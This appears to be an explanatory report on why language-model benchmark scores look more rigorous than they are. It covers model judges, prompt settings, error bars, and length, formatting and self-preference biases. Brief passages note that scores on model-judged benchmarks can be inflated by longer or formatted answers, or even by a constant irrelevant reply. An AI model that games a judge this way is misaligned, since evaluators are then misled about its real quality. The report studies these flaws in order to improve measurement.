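# How model grading, prompt wording and leaderboard tuning make language-model scores look more rigorous than they are

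## How a language model gets its score

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers and outside testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single number, such as 80% correct, which leaderboards use to rank the models. Publishers often print these numbers to a decimal place, sometimes with error bars. The error bars usually account for chance in which questions were on the test, but they do not account for mistakes by a model used to grade the answers, the effect of the prompt's wording, or the effect of developers selecting and training models with a particular leaderboard in mind.

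People outside the laboratories act on these scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, describes benchmarks as central to the marketing of new AI tools. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on the ARC-AGI benchmark. It also lists where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including in the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Investors look at these scores too, since few other public figures put rival developers' products on one scale.

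### One result, step by step

HLE-Diamond is a test of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI made it by cleaning up a larger set called Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, describes how it runs the test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The benchmark's makers choose the tasks, which the leaderboard identifies only by the benchmark's name. The tester can still change what the test measures. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 come with an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that cannot take images only the text of those questions but still grades them on all 1,000, so their scores reflect both the missing images and gaps in their knowledge. Sometimes the tester runs only part of the set. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI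 ran only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified on two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

Next the tester puts each question into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout used for every question. HLE-Diamond has an official template, which tells the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Many benchmarks leave more of these choices to the tester. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at four public code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions. The libraries used different prompts, and their default temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, ranged from 0 to 1. Readers normally can't tell from a published score which prompt or temperature the tester used.

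The model then answers under a set of test settings. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis allows no tools and one try per question. It sets the temperature at 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value, and its software repeats a failed request up to 30 times. The company that hosts the model can also affect the score unintentionally. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut answers off early, which a grader then marks as wrong. The only test setting that Artificial Analysis's rankings show beside the model's name is the reasoning effort, written as "max" or "xhigh".

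The simplest way to grade a model's answers is exact match, in which a program compares each answer with a key. Coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified run the model's code against a suite of tests. People can also read and mark the answers, but this is slow and expensive. HLE-Diamond answers are free text, so Artificial Analysis uses a model judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Its judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with the benchmark's official judge prompt. The benchmark's makers wrote the prompt and Artificial Analysis picked the judge, but the score doesn't show which prompt or judge was used. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that automated grading also pushes testers toward abilities that a machine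 can score easily and away from the ones they care about.

The score is the share of the 1,000 answers that the judge accepted. Ranking models across several tests also requires deciding how much each test counts. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index and gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10%, so a model that gains 10 points on that test rises by one point on the index. Different weights could put the models in a different order. Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, uses no question set. It ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength score per model.

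Artificial Analysis is unusual in publishing nearly all of these choices, though not next to the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It split the results into entries, each one model's score on one benchmark by one metric, and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Academic papers are no better. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate AI, found that 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied to their main model.

 

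A second organisation's measurement would show how much the missing details matter, but few exist. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Even scores with fully disclosed methods may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis and the company Surge AI both run a test called GDP.pdf on the same 100 tasks, but they use different judges and feed the documents to the model in different ways. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are "not directly comparable".

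### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Statisticians express it as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from stable differences between the things measured. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies this ratio to benchmark rankings, where the things measured are models. If 80% of the variance in a table of scores comes from stable differences between models and 20% comes from whatever changes their ranking from one benchmark to the next, reliability is 0.8.

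A measurement is valid if it measures what its makers or users say it does. Validity is harder to establish because an ability such as mathematical reasoning is a construct, which means that nobody can measure it directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes up two checks from 1950s psychology. Scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate both validity and reproducibility.

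High reliability is not evidence of validity. For example, a grading program that wrongly rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2" will reject it every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that automatic graders in general are trivially consistent, even when the signal they produce is distorted.

Two kinds of error lie behind the distinction. Random error pushes a result up on one occasion and down on another, so it shrinks as the tester collects more data. Systematic error pushes results the same way each time, and more data does not remove it. Its average size is the bias. A standard formula puts the two together:

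mean squared error = bias² + variance

The gap between a score and the truth is the sum of two parts, the score minus its long-run average and that average minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term. Over many repetitions, the cross term averages to zero because the score's deviations above and below its average cancel out. The average squared gap is therefore the variance plus the squared bias. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies this formula to grading methods. Checking one sampled answer against the truth is unbiased, but its variance is high when the model is right about half the time. A model judge can introduce systematic bias.

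### Illusory rigour

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the grader marks 80% of the answers correct. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the margin is about 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. With 100,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.25 points.

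Now suppose the grader is lenient and adds 4 points to every model's score, so that the true figure is 76%. The squared bias is 16, whatever the number of questions. The variance is 1.6 with 1,000 questions and 0.016 with 100,000. This hundredfold increase in questions reduces the square root of the mean squared error, a fair measure of how far off the score tends to be, only from 4.2 points to 4.0. The error bars also become less reliable as questions are added. The 95% interval would contain the true figure about 83% of the time with 100 questions, about 12% of the time with 1,000, and practically never with 100,000.

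This is illusory rigour: a precise-looking result whose largest errors are not covered by its stated error bars.

A grader that adds 4 points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking, so it won't mislead a buyer who only wants the better of two models. The ranking can be wrong when the grader adds different amounts. If it adds 4 points to one model's score and 1 to another's, the gap between them shifts by 3 points, whatever the sample size.

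In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model judges on three of the tests in its index. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The same update revised another test, so the new judges may not have caused the whole gain. An error bar based on the number of questions would not have accounted for any part they did cause.

Even random error often goes unreported or comes out too small. Miller noted in 2024 that error bars were largely absent from ordinary question-and-answer tests, and showed that the simple formula can understate the error when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, that formula gave a standard error of 0.44, while one that allows for the grouping gave 1.34. The right margin of error also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation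 Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 2.5-point margin above suits the wider population but is too wide for the benchmark's own questions.

None of this means that developers' published scores are generally inflated. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that the published scores are reliable on one multiple-choice test, although the comparison could easily miss inflation of 2 to 3 points, the size of its standard errors. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison would not detect a systematic bias in its own method.

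### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on how benchmark makers handle these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts coded them.

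Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about four papers in ten had a widely agreed definition. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The most common grading method was exact match, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part, while 17.1% used a model judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

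The review's percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (a relative of Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters). But the shortfall in statistical testing is so large that it would remain even if many papers were miscoded. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential.

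Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark in detail, a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They also note that models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

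## How well model judges agree with people and with themselves

Exact-match grading works only when the tester can write down the correct answer in advance. Nobody can do that for a travel blog post or career advice, so many testers use a model judge instead. Its grades are useful if they are close to those people would give and stay the same when it grades the same answers again.

### What a judge receives and returns

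A model judge is usually an ordinary chatbot prompted to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one.

In pairwise choice, the judge receives a question and two answers, and returns the better answer or a tie. For example, Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed their judges a user's request and two responses, without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge had to justify its choice in at most three sentences and then write A, B or tie on the last line. A program read that line and added up the wins. The drawback of pairwise choice is that the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for 10 models to 4,950 for 100.

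In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score, for example out of 10, so each answer needs only one verdict. Zheng and colleagues expected this method to miss small differences between answers, and its scores to change more than pairwise results when the tester switches judges.

In grading against a reference, the judge is given a reference answer to compare with, as the HLE-Diamond judge is. This helps because a judge can accept a wrong answer even to a problem it can solve. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a pair of answers to each of 10 maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and giving it its own separately written solution as a reference reduced it to 3. This is a large drop, though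 from only 10 questions.

### The 2023 result that made judges standard

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the first part of each question, when both named a winner, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

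The paper reported that model judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This was good news for anyone who needed to compare chatbots quickly, and the use of model judges spread fast. According to *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025), more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on choices between answers, reported results only from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a model judge.

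The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Excluding ties reduced the number of votes behind the GPT-4 figure from 1,343 to 859, so it covers about two thirds of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 and a person agreed on 66% of the votes, and two people agreed on 63%. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did, though people often disagreed with each other.

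### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pick answers at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave their usual mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

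Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with these made-up results:

| Person's verdict | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 4 | 3 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 33 | 3 | 40 |
| Tie | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 33 + 33 + 4 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. By chance, both would say A in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 of the pairs, both would say B in another 0.18, and both would say tie in 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Chance agreement is therefore 0.38, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52.

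A tester could also drop the 20 pairs that the person called a tie. The judge matches the person on 66 of the remaining 80, or 82.5%. A tester can therefore report the same verdicts as 82.5%, 70% or 0.52.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest comparison of judges so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers. They used MT-Bench and two other benchmarks made for testing judges, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as maths and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

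On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, about what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. Their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement was higher than kappa by at least 33.8 points for every judge and by 38.6 points on average.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but the two measures also treat ties differently. Raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa uses all three labels. This difference explains part of the gap, and probably most of it. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would turn the best judge's raw agreement of 0.849 into a kappa of 0.77. Its actual kappa was 0.51, so chance would account for about 8 points of its 34-point gap and ties for the other 26 or so. On JudgeBench and RewardBench, where people's labels include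 no ties, the average gap was only about 24 and 10 points, respectively.

So a kappa near 0.45 on MT-Bench is less bad than it looks next to 83% raw agreement. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% agreement between two people in 2023 also gives a kappa of about 0.45. Many of the questions are matters of taste, so people often disagree, and a judge can't agree closely with all of them.

JudgeBench is a better test of whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. The kappas there ran from 0.27 to 0.88, a range more than four times as wide as on MT-Bench. Judges that looked alike on MT-Bench came apart, as five of the 21 show. In this table from Norman and colleagues, the last two columns are from MT-Bench:

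| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Agreement with itself | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

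Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were less than a point of kappa apart on average. Llama's fall is more serious, because a tester who had checked it only against people's preferences would not have known that it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

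The researchers switched off or restricted the judges' built-in reasoning to keep them comparable, so these results may understate how well some judges can do. They also used the same prompt for every judge, and different wording could have changed some verdicts.

### Judges that repeat the same mistake

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking a judge to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and when the order changed its verdict, it mostly favoured the first answer. Anthropic's Claude-v1 was consistent 24% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because the two answers were often about equally good.

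Norman and colleagues measured position bias as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that ignores position should score zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most position bias, scoring 0.192 and 0.125, but they were also the two most consistent of the judges that were run repeatedly on the same pairs. Qwen's agreement with itself was 0.992, where 1 is perfect.

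A judge can agree with itself every time without evaluating the answers, for example by always picking the first one.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves fewer pairs that show a preference. In Han and Kim's test, the verdicts conflicted on 11% to 22% of pairs, depending on the judge. Assigning the order at random takes only one judgment per pair, and over many comparisons it cancels the average advantage of a position, though single verdicts remain unreliable.

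In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared eight judges on an adversarial benchmark and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdict less often when the order of the answers changed. The smallest judge changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs, but MiniMax M2.7, one of the more accurate, still did so on 14.7%. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of their verdicts on JudgeBench. Position bias is a small problem with judges like these when each pair is judged in both orders.

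### From verdicts to rankings

A leaderboard needs only the order of the models, so a judge can be wrong about many single answers and still produce a good ranking. Suppose model X deserves to win a share w of its comparisons with model Y, and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, whichever model deserves to win. The judge's win rate for X is then

w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(w − 0.5)

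If e is 0.3, a true win rate of 60% becomes 54%, so with enough verdicts the tester will still see that X is ahead. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which the ranking was perfect even though agreement on individual labels was at most 0.61 on any metric and as low as 0.12 on one.

Bias toward one model doesn't cancel out like this, however many verdicts the tester collects. If the judge also shifts 5 points of win rate from X to Y, X drops to 49% and Y comes out ahead. A judge's preference for its own answers, which Arena (2026) measured in September, is one such bias.

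Han and Kim tested this in a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the results. They took 4,000 votes from Arena, covering nine models in 33 pairings, and had five judges from three providers compare the same answers in both orders. They predicted low agreement on single verdicts but a good ranking of the models.

The first half of the prediction came true, with a median kappa of 0.22. This figure is not directly comparable with the MT-Bench kappas, because Han and Kim left out people's tie votes but kept the judges' ties. The judges' ties made up 12% to 22% of each judge's verdicts and could never match a person's vote, which lowers kappa.

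The second half failed because the judges' median Kendall's tau was 0.67, below the required 0.8. Han and Kim used tau to compare each judge's ranking of nine models with the voters' ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Of the 36 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each put 34 in the voters' order and 2 in the opposite order, for a tau of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each reached 0.67. GPT-6 Luna put 15 pairs in the opposite order, for a tau of 0.17.

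Two cheap judges reproduced the voters' ranking well, and two larger models did so less well. The larger models aren't necessarily worse judges of quality. They may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena's voters do, though the study didn't test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result. The ranking also covered only nine models, so a few swapped pairs change tau a lot. Still, a tester who picked one of these five judges without human votes to check it against could have ended up with a ranking close to the voters' or far from it.

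### Asking a second judge

When testers have no human votes, they often repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim measured what this adds, using the three cheap judges, one from each provider, and the 23 pairings in which the voters had a clear favourite.

Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairings. Combining them didn't help, because both got the same pairing wrong. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in only 14 pairings and matched the voters in 7 of those. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku raised its accuracy to 7 out of 8, but left the other 15 pairings undecided.

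Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, as Han and Kim had predicted. All of that gain came from filtering out one bad judge. The filter is useful, but a tester who sees two judges agree can't tell whether the second one added anything.

More judges don't necessarily help either. The majority vote of all five had a tau of 0.78, below the best single judges. Majority voting works when judges' errors are independent, which they usually aren't. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of repeated votes from the same judge, the smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes tended to be wrong on the same questions. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

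Han and Kim also checked how often judges were wrong together. All three cheap judges named a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of those. If their disagreements had been independent, the expected share would have been 3.5%, the product of their separate disagreement rates.

Han and Kim caution against reading this as strong evidence of a shared bias, because each comparison has only one vote. If that voter preferred the answer that most people would find worse, every good judge would disagree with the vote. Han and Kim's data can't separate shared bias from noisy votes, but some of it points to noisy votes. Many votes average out in each of the 23 pairings, and there the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

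### Judges do worst when models are close

The nine models in that study came from several companies and included both strong and weaker ones. Developers more often need to know whether a small change to their own model helped.

Xu and colleagues compared eight automatic evaluations, most of which use a model judge, with Arena's ranking from May 2024. One was the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, which scores a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed reference model. Its Kendall's tau with Arena was 0.87 across all the models, but only 0.20 across pairs of models less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues chose that limit because recent papers reported improvements of about that size. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.20 means that AlpacaEval ordered about 60% of these pairs the same way Arena's voters did, compared with 50% for guessing.

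The other evaluations also did much worse on close pairs. Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts with a model judge, fell from 0.77 to 0.21 at the same margin. MT-Bench fell from 0.79 to 0.35 for models less than half a point apart on its ten-point scale.

Some of this fall would happen even with a perfect judge, because Arena's own ranking of two nearly equal models is uncertain and the sets of close pairs are small. Even so, a high correlation over a wide range of models provides almost no support for a developer's claimed gain of 2 points. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for the most closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

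Judge errors make closely matched models easy to misrank. Under the win-rate formula, a judge with a 30% error rate reduces a true win rate of 52% to 50.8%, so a bias of one percentage point against the better model is enough to reverse the order.

### The same judge on another day

A model judge can change its verdicts when rerun on the same answers. Testers would expect the verdicts to stay the same, especially at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most likely next word. Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They had a judge rank ten candidates, and sent 100 identical requests to the same model name a day later. The judge returned the same full ranking 78 times, but the study required 99.

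Zhu and Zhang got the same ranking about 80% of the time whether they repeated requests within one day or across days, so the passing of a day didn't cause the changes. They found similar instability at four providers. A likely reason is that a provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. When two candidates are almost tied, this can change the output.

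How much this matters depends on what the tester uses the judge for. In half of the 22 rankings that changed, only two neighbouring candidates swapped places. The judge's top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases. Across all cases, 98.6% of candidate pairs kept their order, so a leaderboard built from pairwise wins would barely change.

Rankings were much less consistent in an earlier part of the study, where Zhu and Zhang asked a model how likely each of four solutions was to be correct and ranked the solutions by its replies. The median correlation between repeated rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. But in about 84% of the tasks the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The result shows how a judge performs when it has to make finer distinctions than it can, and is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The judges that Han and Kim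 ran three times gave identical results on 81% to 100% of the comparisons.

### When the judge's version changes

Scores can change much more when a judge model is updated than when the same version grades the same work again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study, measured how strictly 12 models graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, using single-answer grading.

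On the Portuguese exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges' average scores were 219 points apart on the same essays. Yet the correlations between the judges' scores and human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding the same number of points to every essay's score doesn't change the correlation, so this usual check would not have revealed the largest difference between the judges.

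Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors. Grading strictness changed in all five cases, by up to 133 points. In the largest case, a school that switched to the new version would have seen its average fall by 133 points with no change in its students' writing. The new versions may also have run on different server software, so the study doesn't show that the models alone caused the shifts.

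Grading each essay several times didn't fix this, because averaging removes random error but not the judges' strictness. One or two gradings per essay already gave a stable score, but on the Portuguese exam and three of the four English essay sets, the judges remained less accurate than a second trained human grader.

Newer or larger judges do not always agree better with people. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases on four datasets and found no significant gain from one release to the next. Going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one benchmark but slightly lowered it on another. Anyone comparing this year's scores with last year's therefore needs to know whether the judge changed and, if it did, should ideally regrade some of the old answers with the new judge.

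### When judges are worth using

Even so, model judges are very cheap. The comparison by Han and Kim took 50,000 verdicts, not counting trial runs, and the judging cost about $157, or about a third of a cent per verdict. A developer who trains dozens of versions of a model can have a judge compare them all overnight, which would be impractical with people.

Speed also matters for public leaderboards, because a new model starts with no human votes. In July, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model an immediate score while votes accumulate.

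A well-matched judge may also need fewer verdicts than people do. Han and Kim repeatedly sampled their data to find how many verdicts it took to identify the voters' favourite at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23 pairings with a clear gap, while 8 of the pairings took 50 or more human votes. A single judge's verdicts vary less because it applies roughly the same standard each time, whereas voters differ in taste and attention.

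Only judges whose preferences already match the voters' have that advantage. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the voters' favourite in 8, 6 and 16 of the 23 pairings respectively, even with the largest available samples of up to 100 verdicts. For those pairings, a small set of human labels that revealed the mismatch would have been more useful than another thousand verdicts.

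## Judges that favour length, style and their own answers

Showing each pair of answers in both orders cancels a judge's average position bias. It doesn't correct a preference for features of the answers themselves, such as length, formatting or familiar phrasing, because these are the same in either order.

### Length and AlpacaEval's correction

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as the tendency to favour longer answers even when their quality is comparable or lower. The bias is hard to measure because longer answers often cover more of the question. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time could be biased or could be correctly choosing the better answer.

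A developer could raise a model's original AlpacaEval score, its win rate against the fixed reference model, by making it write more. In 2024 AlpacaEval's makers added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of a win = model effect + length effect + question effect

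The log-odds of a win rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, and it levels off when the difference is very large. The question effect accounts for some questions being harder than others. After fitting the formula, AlpacaEval sets the length effect to zero and recalculates the win rate.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of this to longer answers. Removing the length effect leaves a log-odds of 0.11, or a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

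The correction gives no credit for length, so a model that writes more because it answers more completely loses some of the score it deserves. It also adjusts only for length, and there are many other ways to raise a judge's score. A constant, irrelevant reply once scored highly on a model-judged benchmark.

Length and formatting also influence human voters. In August 2024, Arena (formerly LMArena) adjusted its ranking, which is based on human votes, for the length and formatting of answers, and the order of the models changed. A judge that agrees well with voters may therefore have learned to favour the same presentation, and anyone checking it against their votes would count this bias as accuracy.

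### Why measurements of length bias disagree

In 2026 several groups measured length bias and got very different results. Norman and colleagues found almost none. On MT-Bench, all 21 of their judges had length-bias scores below 0.011, and 17 had scores below 0.005.

Yang and colleagues found much more length bias when they added the same harmless padding text to answers in an adversarial benchmark. Their measure of the bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the more accurate MiniMax models.

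In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that some model judges favour longer answers and others do not. The test included 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and the correct verdict was a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, a clear preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12.

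In a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026).

Both results can be true because, in Soumik's score, verdicts that move toward the longer answer cancel those that move toward the shorter one. If 18 verdicts in 100 moved each way, the score would be zero and the reversal rate would be 36%. A score near zero is reassuring for a leaderboard that averages thousands of verdicts, but the individual verdicts can still be unreliable. Reversal rates can be too high, since they may include verdicts that would have changed anyway if the tester had run the judge twice.

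*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the verdict changes expected by chance from its results. After that subtraction, lengthening the better answer in a pair changed between 10 and 19 verdicts per hundred for five judges from 2026, but only 4 and 7 for two judges from 2024. On the study's other length test, none of the five newer judges exceeded the threshold of 5 per hundred.

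This doesn't necessarily mean that newer judges like long answers more. If a judge already preferred the better answer, any change in its verdict must be a switch away from that answer. The newer judges may have been marking answers down for padding, which many people would consider good judgment.

The kind of text that the tester adds also matters. A judge that rewards generic padding is making a mistake, because the padding adds nothing. But if an expanded answer contains a useful example or caveat, preferring it isn't clearly a bias. Soumik's judges responded to more than length, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it 88% to 100% of the time.

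Unlike all these tests, MT-Bench pairs ordinary answers by different models, which vary in content as well as length. The difference in content may decide most verdicts, which could leave length with little measurable influence. Length would still matter when two answers are equally good, which is common when a developer compares two versions of the same model. I would not read the near-zero figures on MT-Bench as evidence that length is safe to ignore in such comparisons.

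Longer answers also tend to get better grades in ordinary use. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank all the answers. They compared answers to the same question under the same judge, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight. Completeness was one of the five grading criteria, so the longer answers may have deserved some of this advantage.

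### Style

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared answers in plain prose with answers in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown. In an early version of the test, the formatted answer always came first, but position bias was at most 0.04, far too small to explain most of these scores.

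Presentation also affected GPT-4o's verdicts in the Microsoft and Yonsei preprint. The model reversed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list, according to EconoTimes. The average reversal rate across five features of presentation was 28.6%.

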